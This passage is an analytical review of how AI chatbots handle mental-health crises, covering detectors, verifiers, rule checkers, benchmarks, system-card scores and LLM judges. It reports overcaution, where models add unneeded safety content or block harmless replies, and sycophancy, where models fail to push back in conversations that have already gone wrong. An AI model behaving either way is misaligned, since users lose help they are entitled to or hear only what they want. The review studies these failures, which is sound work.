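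A second test used exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model helps a client question an unhelpful thought. The team added a mention of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 harmless exercises. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Exposure therapy: suitable reply (175 moments close to crisis) | Added distress: no needless safety content | Added distress: exercise completed |
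|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The paper appears to have no published reply, but there are good objections to its conclusion. The most important is that the study never compares a model before and after safety training. BN and colleagues attribute the failures to that training, but a model may also calm a patient because its training data contains far more everyday comforting than exposure therapy. GPT-OSS-20B's unfinished answers may be unrelated to safety, since it left 8% of the exercises incomplete even without the added distress.

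The two tests also give conflicting results. Claude did best in exposure therapy but added the most safety content in the other test, while Qwen and Gemini did the reverse. This contradicts BN and colleagues' conclusion that the same models fail in both. If safety training caused a general conflict with therapy, the results should be more consistent.

Some of the penalised behaviour is arguably correct. In the second test, Claude typically acknowledged the thoughts of self-harm, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The prompt allowed crisis resources only for imminent danger, but under the VERA-MH rubric, a model should make a short safety check, and a therapist who ignored such a remark would alarm many clinicians.

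The paper's most striking result, a sharp drop in quality at the highest level of risk, is based on six moments. GPT-5.4 assigned the risk levels, and it classed the hostage memory as imminent risk, although that category was meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The category therefore includes at least one case of the confusion that the study criticises in Gemini. The paper also gives Claude's score for suitable replies at this level as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. No clinician rated any reply, and the three judges agreed poorly on what was suitable, with average scores ranging from 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.90 for GPT-5.4.

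The examples are still persuasive, because Gemini's misunderstanding of the hostage memory is clear without a statistical test. They also show how much the right reply depends on the setting. In one of the replies that OpenAI published with its GPT-5 update, the model guides a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts through naming things they can see, touch and hear. That is a sensible way to help this user, but BN and colleagues count this kind of grounding as a serious error during exposure.

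A general chatbot usually has no information about whether a therapist is guiding the user, so it is reasonable for it to err towards comforting them and asking about safety. A company that builds a therapy product knows the setting, so its clinicians can rank replies within real treatment protocols, including moments when the best reply leaves the patient distressed and moments when a new disclosure means the exercise has to stop. To find out whether general safety training makes it harder for a model to respond well in these moments, researchers would need to train the same base model with and without that training and have exposure therapists judge the replies.

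## Detectors, verifiers and rules around the chat model

A company that builds on another developer's chat model often cannot retrain it on clinicians' feedback. The company can still put guardrails around the model, such as a detector that reads each message, a second model that checks the detector's flags, or fixed rules that inspect a reply before the user sees it. It can test and replace each part separately, but each depends on the one before it.

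### One message through three stages

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes a system built by the digital health company Sword Health. The system combines a fine-tuned classifier, a prompted verifier and written guidance for the chat model. It might have to assess a user who spends five messages describing a lost job and sleepless nights, then writes "they'd all manage better without me".

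1. The classifier, a model with 4 billion weights, reads the message and everything before it, and chooses one of three labels: safe, self-harm or harm to others. Sword Health tuned it for high recall, so it should flag this message. If it chose "safe", the chat model would answer as usual and no later stage would examine the message.
2. The verifier, which the team calls a pass-gate, is GPT-5-chat with a prompt that contains a clinical policy. It dismisses figures of speech, academic questions and memories with no sign of current danger, and confirms present or future risk. An indirect statement like this one calls for clarification.
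3. Software then adds instructions to the chat model's prompt. They tell the model to acknowledge what the user said, ask about the danger if it is unclear, offer a crisis line if it is imminent, and continue the conversation. The chat model writes the reply itself. The system keeps the guidance active over later turns, so it does not have to start again with each message.

If the user had written "this job search is killing me", the classifier might still have raised a flag, but the pass-gate should have dismissed it, and the user would have noticed nothing.

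Ash pairs a high-recall classifier with a slower verifier in much the same way, though Stamatis and colleagues describe the result as a banner rather than a change to the reply. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, describes a system that either finds no issue, shows resources and continues, or applies a "static block" in high-risk situations. A fixed message is predictable, and clinicians can approve every word of it. But *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that breaking off a mental health conversation can itself be a safety failure, because it removes support and may teach people not to disclose. Guided replies avoid this problem, but nobody can check their exact wording in advance.

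### The classifier underneath

Sword Health trained its classifier with the method from MindGuard, one of its earlier projects. For MindGuard, Farinhas and colleagues wrote roughly 300 scenarios with clinicians' input. One language model played the patient and another played the therapist. A judge model, GLM-4.6, then labelled each of the patient's messages five times, and the majority label became the training label. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 38% of them unsafe, which the team used to fine-tune two small models.

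The judge was given the whole conversation when it labelled a message, but the classifier gets only what came before. A vague remark at turn 3 may therefore be labelled "unsafe" because of what the patient said at turn 7. Training on such labels could help a classifier detect early hints, or make it flag vague remarks that are usually not followed by anything unsafe.

The test conversations came from people. Ten psychologists played patients in chats with an AI therapist, and three others labelled 1,134 of their messages. About 42 of the messages (3.7%) were unsafe. Farinhas and colleagues compared the classifiers at the thresholds where each caught 90% or 95% of these messages:

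| Classifier | False-alarm rate at 90% recall | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |

At 90% recall, the 4B model would raise about 45 false alarms alongside 38 correct flags, while Llama Guard, a general safety filter from Meta, would raise about 72 false alarms. This is a useful improvement for such a small model. But the difference between 90% and 95% recall is only two messages, and the team chose the thresholds using the test set. A developer has to set a threshold before seeing live messages, so the rates in use could be quite different.

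The labels also reflect a particular definition of danger. Training examples labeled safe include passive suicidal ideation when the person has strong protective factors, such as close family ties. A service that wants to respond to every wish to be dead would need different labels.

In a second test, simulated patients began with an ordinary problem and revealed a crisis at a set point. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist, the 4B classifier cut the share of conversations without an immediate safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%. GLM-4.6 also graded this test and had labelled the classifier's training data, so the classifier may have learned the grader's criteria for a crisis. Every scenario also contained a crisis, so a classifier that flagged every message would have done very well.

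### What a second stage gains and loses

A verifier can only remove flags. Let $a$ be the share of correct flags that it keeps and $b$ the share of false alarms that it keeps. The ratio of correct flags to false alarms then changes to

$$\frac{TP_{\text{after}}}{FP_{\text{after}}} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{TP_{\text{before}}}{FP_{\text{before}}}$$

and sensitivity falls to $a$ times its earlier value. A verifier that keeps 99% of correct flags and 16% of false alarms improves the ratio about sixfold.

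Those are roughly the figures for Sword Health's pass-gate on single messages from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The gate did much less on Reddit posts from CRADLE Bench:

| | Aegis, classifier only | Aegis, with pass-gate | CRADLE Bench, classifier only | CRADLE Bench, with pass-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
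| Precision | 90.7% | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.4% |

On CRADLE Bench, the gate removed only about a fifth of the false alarms. A second stage helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Both models probably flag posts from people who are in distress but not in crisis, whereas perhaps only the smaller one flags figures of speech.

Whether the gate is worth the crises it discards depends on how common crises are. If a million messages included 500 crises, then at the Aegis rates the classifier would catch 444 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The gate would remove about 84,000 of those false alarms but discard five or six of the 444 crises, so it would remove some 15,000 false alarms for each crisis lost. If half of all messages were crises, it would remove only about eight for each crisis lost. A developer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should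 therefore use this gate on ordinary traffic but not on a line where most callers are in danger. Even with the gate, ordinary traffic would still produce about 36 false alarms for every correct flag.

The estimate of lost crises is rough because, judging from the confidence intervals, the fall in sensitivity on Aegis comes from only two or three messages. The study doesn't report what kind of messages they were. A verifier told to dismiss past events could easily discard ongoing abuse described in the past tense, as models did in CRADLE-Dialogue. An average loss of one percentage point would be more worrying if all the missed messages were indirect disclosures.

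People can verify the flags instead. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a telehealth service's system in which a model flagged possible crisis messages and specialists reviewed them. In the prospective test, the model had 98% sensitivity and 66% precision, so about a third of its flags were false. The daily median time before a specialist triaged a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. The service already had specialists to read patients' messages, whereas a general chatbot has no such staff and a far smaller share of its messages involve a crisis.

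### The safety layer on and off

Sword Health's main experiment tested the whole system. The team turned CRADLE Bench posts into 200 patient profiles, and a language model played each patient in conversations with GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Each conversation ran with the safety layer on until the pass-gate first confirmed a risk. It then split into two versions with the same history, and the chat model received the guidance in one and continued without any in the other.

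Five outside psychologists, who did not know they were comparing two conditions, rated the responses in conversations where they had found a risk. The table shows the estimated probability of each rating.

| Rating | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on | Qwen3.5-27B, layer off | Qwen3.5-27B, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper response | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
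| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No real response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The size of GPT-5-chat's improvement is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval of 7 to 50 percentage points. Qwen's interval is 39 to 74 points. With the layer, the two models performed at almost the same level, which is encouraging for services that can't afford the best chat model. But even with Qwen, the layer sends flagged messages to GPT-5-chat for verification, so a service that chose an open model for privacy would have to replace the pass-gate and test the system again.

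Better detection was probably not the main cause of the improvement. The "off" columns show that even without the layer, both models almost always responded to the danger in some way, but often too weakly. The guidance described what a full response contains. Goel and colleagues similarly found that giving models a written protocol helped far more than giving them a risk label.

The experiment therefore lacks an important comparison with a chat model that always has the same guidance in its system prompt and has no detector. If that worked as well in a crisis, the detector would only serve to keep crisis guidance out of conversations that don't need it. The study can't show how well the layer does this, because the psychologists rated responses only in conversations with a risk. The layer flagged about 20 of the 136 conversations that the psychologists had labelled safe, but nobody measured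 how the guidance affected the replies in those conversations.

All the false alarms concerned harm to others. Whenever the layer flagged a conversation for self-harm, a psychologist had also found that risk. For harm to others, precision was 84% when one psychologist's concern was enough to count as a risk, but only 55% when a majority had to agree. Threats seem harder to assess than suicide risk, for clinicians as well as software, because someone has to judge whether a threat is specific enough to act on.

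The layer was also slow to flag some conversations. It caught 92% of the unsafe conversations but only 57% of the individual unsafe messages. Its first flag came on the same message as the psychologists' in 55% of unsafe conversations, one message later in 14%, and at least two messages later in 21%. In the rest, it came early or never came. A two-message delay can matter, because someone who has just hinted at suicide keeps getting ordinary replies. The comparison is somewhat harsh, though, because the team measured the delay from the first message that any psychologist marked. When two or more psychologists found a risk in the same conversation, they chose the same first message only 61% of the time.

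Sword Health funded the study and employs nine of its ten authors, and the tenth has received an honorarium from the company. The same team wrote the guidance and the rating scale, and both favor replies that name the concern and offer suitable resources. Independent psychologists and a paired design make the result more credible than an automated grade would be, but the patients were simulated.

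### Verily's ready-made filter

A service that does not want to build its own detector can use one from a vendor such as Verily, a health technology company that began under Alphabet's ownership. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes Verily's filter as a GPT-type language model that relies on "advanced prompt engineering and clinical reasoning". The filter first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then sorts the crises into eight types without rechecking the first decision. The paper doesn't name the model or print the prompt, so nobody else can reproduce the filter.

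Verily's own test set has 1,800 short messages written by language models, half of them crises. For suicide, the filter had a sensitivity of 94.4%, compared with 67.5% for OpenAI's moderation model, and a specificity of 99.0%, compared with 82.5%. The sensitivity comparison is fair, but the specificity comparison is badly misleading.

The false positive and false negative labels must be swapped in the table of errors by crisis type. The table lists 41 false positives and 293 false negatives for OpenAI's model on suicide, but the set contains only about 126 messages involving suicide. The model's sensitivity of 67.5% means it caught 85 of them and missed 41, so the 293 are false alarms. The same swap affects the other crisis types and NVIDIA's filter.

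All but one of those 293 false alarms were messages that showed a crisis other than suicide. OpenAI's categories did not match Verily's, so Nelson and colleagues counted any flag from OpenAI's model as a prediction of suicide. A correct flag on a violent threat therefore became a false alarm for suicide. The other 85 of the model's 378 flags were on messages that did involve suicide. Its specificity on ordinary messages was 99.9%, slightly higher than the 99.2% of Verily's filter. OpenAI's model flagged too few messages, missing 523 of the 900 crises, although many of those were of types it was never meant to detect.

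The test was also easy, because the harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly. A second test used 794 human-written messages from Aegis, again half of them crises. The last column gives $d'$, which measures how well a detector separates crisis messages from harmless ones, calculated from the error counts.

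| Filter | Crises missed (of 397) | False alarms (of 397) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 7 | 56 | 3.2 |
| NVIDIA | 37 | 45 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 47 | 40 | 2.5 |

Verily's filter flagged messages more readily than the others, but it also had the highest $d'$, so its advantage did not come only from flagging more. On the outside test, its sensitivity was 98.2%, but its specificity fell to 85.9%, from a higher figure on Verily's own test. If 0.5% of messages were crises, the paper's projected precision would be 38% based on Verily's own test and 3.4% based on the outside one.

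ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* shows a similar gap for an open-source classifier from the Canadian research institute Mila. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.99 on held-out synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of harder cases with indirect or coded language. F1 and recall are different measures, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

Verily funded the study of its filter, and eight of the nine authors are employees with equity in the company. One of those eight was also one of the two clinicians who reviewed the Aegis labels and changed 55 of them. The result may still be right, but a prospective customer should repeat the test on its own messages. Outside checks can also find failures in finished products. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) covers an independent evaluation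 in which OpenAI's health product triggered its crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm.

### Rules that clinicians write

Classifiers and verifiers give verdicts that are hard to trace to a reason. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make every verdict traceable. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules for a chatbot's replies:

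- If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
- If the user's difficulties are moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication that it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour.

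A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, first answers factual questions about the message and the reply, such as whether the user mentions lethal means and whether the reply names a medication. There are sixteen facts, and a simple text search supplies the last one, whether 988 or 911 appears. Ordinary software then applies the rules. The first rule, for example, is

$$\text{violation} = (\text{crisis} \lor \text{self-harm context}) \land \lnot\,\text{recognised number}$$

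where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Suppose a user describes recent self-harm but only mild distress, and the reply is kind and recommends a therapist. The context is self-harm and neither number appears, so the software blocks the reply and substitutes a message with resources. It also records which rule and which facts led to this.

Lyu and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify seven properties of the rules, and checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts for gaps and contradictions. This guarantees that the rules behave as written, but the facts may still be wrong because a model supplies fifteen of them.

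### The judge that ignored the helpline

The team compared the rules with an LLM judge on 294 exchanges. The judge used the same model and rule text but decided in one step whether each reply broke a rule. The two methods reached the same final outcome only 35% of the time.

Of the 294 replies, 65 already contained 988 or 911, but the judge still flagged 55 of those as needing a crisis resource. When the team asked the same model whether the reply contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54 of the 55. The model failed to apply the rule even though it could find the number. Letting the judge explain its reasoning reduced the number of flagged replies only from 55 to 54.

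The rule system cannot make this mistake, because a text search determines its answer. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the comparison, as the judge did not receive the search result. But any developer could give a judge that result, and the experiment is a good reason to let ordinary software handle whatever it can check exactly.

The judge did better on other measures. Clinicians labelled 81 exchanges as not breaking the crisis-resource rule, but the rule system reported a violation in 48.1% of them and the judge in 28.4%. Each missed two of the 13 real violations. In a sample of 50 plainly harmless exchanges, the rule system blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked four. The rule system took about 14 seconds per exchange, compared with four for the judge.

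Much of the overblocking occurs because the software defaults to the more dangerous answer when the model cannot determine a fact. It treats an unclear crisis signal as a crisis and an unclear context as self-harm. The engineers chose this policy, and the clinicians kept it after seeing the overblocking it caused.

After the clinicians clarified several points, including that self-injury without suicidal intent should trigger the first rule, the engineers reworded the factual questions to match. The drawback became clear after this revision, when the system blocked 80 of 500 replies to borderline health prompts (16.0%), up from 30 (6.0%).

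Because the system stores its facts, the team could find the cause by recombining old and new parts:

| Facts from | Rules | Replies blocked (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Old questions | Old | 30 |
| New questions | Old | 74 |
| New questions | New | 80 |

The new questions caused most of the increase. A narrower definition of acute distress led the model to give answers outside the permitted format in 56 cases. The software treated these answers as undetermined, and the cautious policy then classified all 56 cases as crises. This small change in wording had a much larger effect than the clinicians' changes to the rules.

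Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for users. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed through it unchanged. Most of the others got an extra line recommending a professional, nearly always because the model could not determine how distressed or impaired the person was. Treating unknown facts as harmless would have cut the blocked replies from 80 to 24, but the study's data cannot show how many crises that would miss. Sending every uncertain case to a human would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500.

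The rules also reflect the views of two trainees in one country. A reply that gives a British user the right British helpline breaks the first rule, because it contains neither American number. A service in another country would need its own list and clinicians. The traceable record still helps anyone who has to find out why a system started blocking harmless replies, but nobody has yet tested whether outside auditors can use it to correct errors.

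### Remembering risk between chats

The rule system reads a single exchange, and Sword Health's classifier reads a single conversation, so neither would connect a despairing conversation on Monday with an ordinary-looking request on Thursday. OpenAI designed its safety summaries for this case. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a note and how long to keep using it.

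OpenAI reported the results in May 2026, together with those of new training for long conversations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The top row is mainly evidence about the model's training, because a model can read earlier messages in the same conversation without a note. The bottom row is better evidence about summaries.

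OpenAI gives no starting rates, as with its live-traffic figures for GPT-5, and doesn't say whether the 50% is a relative improvement or a rise of 50 percentage points. If the rate grew by half, it started no higher than 67%, so the older system failed at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests, or at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points. The tests were deliberately hard, so ordinary failure rates would be lower.

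The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. That average could mean that most notes had a trivial flaw, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest got the lowest score. A serious error could affect later chats. If someone asks how to help a suicidal friend and the note records the user as suicidal, ChatGPT may treat an innocent question days later as a warning sign. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats, but it did not publish how often a note causes a false alarm.

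A safety summary is also a mental health record that the user may not know exists. OpenAI says it keeps the notes "only for a limited time" and does not use them for general personalisation. The announcement does not specify how long that is, or whether users can read, correct or delete the notes or opt out. Letting users see the notes would help them correct mistakes, though some might then hide their distress. A shorter retention period would reduce the privacy risk, but the system would lose earlier notes on people whose crises develop over weeks.

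## Testing, repairing and testing again

A change to any part of a crisis system can cause new errors. When Lyu and colleagues reworded the questions behind their rules, the system began to block harmless replies far more often. Iterative benchmarking is a routine for finding a fault, repairing it and checking what else the repair changed.

### The testing cycle

1. Name one gap precisely enough to count, such as helping with a practical task without asking about signs that the user is preparing to die.
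2. Write cases that show the gap and harmless cases that resemble them, and set some of both aside as a held-out test.
3. Have clinicians label the cases or grade the replies, without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Measure the current version.
5. Change one thing, for example a paragraph of the system prompt.
6. Test the new version on the held-out crisis cases.
7. Test it on the held-out harmless cases to count new false alarms.
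8. Release it, ideally to a small share of users first.
9. Monitor real conversations, including some that no detector flagged.
10. Turn the failures into new cases and start again.

OpenAI's five-step process for GPT-5 has the same outline. The fifth step is easy to neglect when a release is due, but if a developer changes the prompt and the model together, a better score does not show which change to keep. If clinicians write ten variations on one scenario, all ten belong on the same side of the split in the second step. Otherwise, the held-out test contains near-copies of cases the developer has already studied.

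### One cycle with numbers

Suppose a chatbot responds well in 240 of 300 held-out crisis conversations, or 80%. The developer adds a paragraph to the system prompt, and the new version responds well in 85%. If the developer tested the two versions on separate sets of 300 conversations, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{300} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{300}} \approx 0.031$$

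or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −1.1 to 11.1 points, so the new version could be slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true rise of this size, the developer would need about 900 conversations per version.

Testing both versions on the same 300 conversations usually gives a clearer answer. Some conversations are harder than others, and with separate sets one version may simply get the easier ones. With the same set, only the conversations whose result changed matter. If the new version fixes $b$ of them and breaks $c$, the standard error is

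$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Each row below describes a rise from 80% to 85% on the same 300 conversations:

| Fixed | Broken | Standard error | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.6 points | 1.8 to 8.2 |
| 40 | 25 | 2.7 points | −0.2 to 10.2 |
| 51 | 36 | 3.1 points | −1.1 to 11.1 |

The last row shows what to expect if the two versions' results on the same conversation are unrelated, in which case pairing has no benefit. The improvement is clear in the first row. The developer can also read the five broken conversations, which may reveal what is wrong with the new paragraph.

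Chat models can reply differently to the same message, so some results would change even if the developer changed nothing. The developer can see how many by running the old version twice. Pairing results from the old and new versions also works less well with simulated users, because the two conversations diverge after the chatbot's first reply.

The harmless cases need the same analysis. Suppose the old version asked a needless question about suicide in 6 of 300 harmless conversations and the new one in 15, with ten new false alarms and one that disappeared. If the change had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Suppose also that one in 50 such requests comes from someone at risk. Among 10,000 requests, the new version would then respond well to about ten more people at risk and ask about 290 more people a needless question. If the only harm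 to those 290 people is one kindly worded question, the change is probably worth making.

A perfect test score also doesn't rule out failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, known as the rule of three. With no failures in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

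### The choice of test changes the result

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from three tests of how Claude responds to conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests covered the model alone, without the system prompt or the claude.ai crisis banner. Anthropic trains Claude for these conversations with reinforcement learning, using people's preferences and data based on Anthropic's view of Claude's character. In-house experts advise on this training. The services in the crisis banner come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries.

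| Share of appropriate replies | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Conversations that had already gone wrong | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scores almost as well as its successor, Opus 4.5, on single messages, but 30 and 55 points lower on the other two tests. Sonnet 4.5 matches Opus 4.5 on the single-message test but scores 18 points lower on the last one. A developer who ran only the single-message test would have had little reason to replace Opus 4.1 and no reason to prefer one of the newer models over the other.

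For the third test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and had each model continue them from a point partway through. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of which were poor, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. Like OpenAI's hard conversations, the test therefore measures how well a model recovers from an older model's mistakes, and it may exaggerate the progress since Opus 4.1.

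The choice of test mattered even more for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an automated audit with simulated users, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when the models had to continue older real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Haiku did best because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive.

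### A regression and two rounds of repair

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report newer scores. The company's policy experts specify a simulated user, another Claude model plays that user, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. This is a strict standard, because if each reply were acceptable 95% of the time and errors were independent, only about 60% of ten-reply conversations would pass.

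The table combines Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Claude.ai does not offer the Mythos models.

| Model | Card | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | June | 70% (±13) | – |
| Mythos 5 | June | 54% (±14) | – |
| Fable 5 | June | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | September | 58% (±14) | 100% |
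| Fable 5.1 | September | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | September | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |

All the models in the September card scored between 98.8% and 99.7% on single risky messages without a system prompt, so this test no longer distinguishes between them.

The 16-point fall from Mythos Preview (70%) to Mythos 5 (54%) is within the margin of error of about 19 points. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored four points apart even though they use the same underlying model. The transcripts provide better evidence of a regression. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute and that research has not shown to reduce the urge. It also more often gave users a diagnosis they had not mentioned.

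Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch, and both faults became less common there. The prompt did less to stop the model from describing self-harm as an effective way to cope, so Anthropic left that problem for later training.

By September, training had apparently fixed part of this. Even without the prompt, Fable 5.1 suggested substitute behaviours less often than its predecessor, but it still tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic added another instruction, which again helped only partly. Reviewers also considered it an improvement that the model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often. In April, Anthropic had used the prompt for Opus 4.7 to tell Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions", so Anthropic has either changed its standard or draws a finer distinction than that wording suggests.

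The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 points, far more than chance would explain. If Anthropic measured the gain on the same scenarios in which its reviewers had found the faults, the gain on new scenarios is probably smaller. The prompt also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, from 0% to 0.45%.

Anthropic updates its tests between releases and warns that this changes older models' scores, so these scores do not show that Claude has become worse since Opus 4.5, which scored 86%. They also do not cover the newest versions, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. A developer whose product runs on Claude needs to repeat its own crisis tests at each update, even if the developer has changed nothing.

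### How far to trust an automated judge

Clinicians cannot grade thousands of conversations after every change, so most developers use an LLM judge, and its errors become part of the score.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulating two conversations with each of 100 personas, with up to 30 turns per conversation. The judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. In each of the five dimensions, questions about the most serious faults come first, and the first fault the judge finds sets the rating, so a developer can see which behaviour to repair. But the judge skips the remaining questions in that dimension, so a successful repair may only expose the next fault and leave the rating unchanged.

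In the validation study, Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six clinicians rated each one, and four models judged the same conversations. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| The other three judges with the consensus | 0.77 to 0.82 |
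| The four judges with one another | 0.78 |
| The same judge over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

These are good results for such a difficult task, but the judges were weaker on the most serious failures. When the clinicians' consensus was that a chatbot's behaviour had high potential for harm, the judges agreed only 77% to 85% of the time. The clinicians also sometimes disagreed with each other, most often between the best rating and the worst.

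A judge like this makes improvements look smaller. Suppose it catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If a repair cuts the true failure rate from 20% to 15%, the measured rate will fall from 20% to 16.25%. The measured and true rates match before the repair only because the missed failures and false alarms happen to cancel out. The measured improvement is a quarter smaller than the real one, so the developer needs nearly twice as many conversations to confirm it.

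The simulated users were less convincing than the judges. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average and complained mainly about repetition. The users' openness matched their instructions in only 36.5% of ratings, so a test may include fewer guarded users than planned. Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, employed all six clinicians. The study tested an earlier version with ten personas instead of 100.

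### Agreement about the crisis, disagreement about the reply

*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared three language models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as judges of 3,000 chatbot replies from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. All three had the same instructions. Their ratings agreed well on whether there was a crisis (alpha of 0.80) but poorly on whether the reply showed real empathy (0.24). The judges often rewarded hollow warmth, although their instructions were to mark it down.

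The judges' agreement on how well the chatbot had handled a crisis was fairly high (0.77), but their pass marks differed widely. Claude failed 30.8% of these replies, GPT 26.7% and Gemini 9.7%. A developer who switched from Claude to Gemini between two versions of the chatbot could cut the reported failure rate by about two-thirds without improving the chatbot.

Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini rated replies from its own model family 0.99 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other judges did. Their published averages imply that Gemini also rated other families' replies about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, so more than half of the gap is general leniency and around 0.4 points is a preference for its own family. Averaging the three judges' scores would reduce the effect of the leniency but not remove it.

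Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. One psychologist labelled 173 of the replies and found a crisis in 12. Claude missed two of these, and GPT and Gemini missed three each. Keeman and Keeman consider the crisis flag ready to use because the judges' false alarms outnumbered the crises they missed. This is weak evidence, because almost any detector will do the same when crises are rare. Twelve cases are too few to measure sensitivity well, and missing two or three of them is no reason for confidence. The psychologist had also helped to design the test.

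### A repair that took three attempts

Keeman and Keeman then built their own judge by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an open model, on a weighted mix of the three judges' scores. Guided by the psychologist's ratings, they gave more weight on each measure to the judges they trusted most. Their paper is a rare published example of repairs that caused new faults.

The first version found 40% of the failing replies, up from 22% before training. But its agreement with the target on whether there was a crisis (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.65 to 0.03. The crisis label was the last item in the required answer, and the model had learned to stop just before it.

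For the second version, the team moved the label earlier, and agreement rose to 0.84. But this version graded advice and personal boundaries far too harshly. Failing replies were rare, so the team had shown each one to the model three times. Most of them failed on advice or boundaries, so the repetition made such failures look about twice as common as they were.

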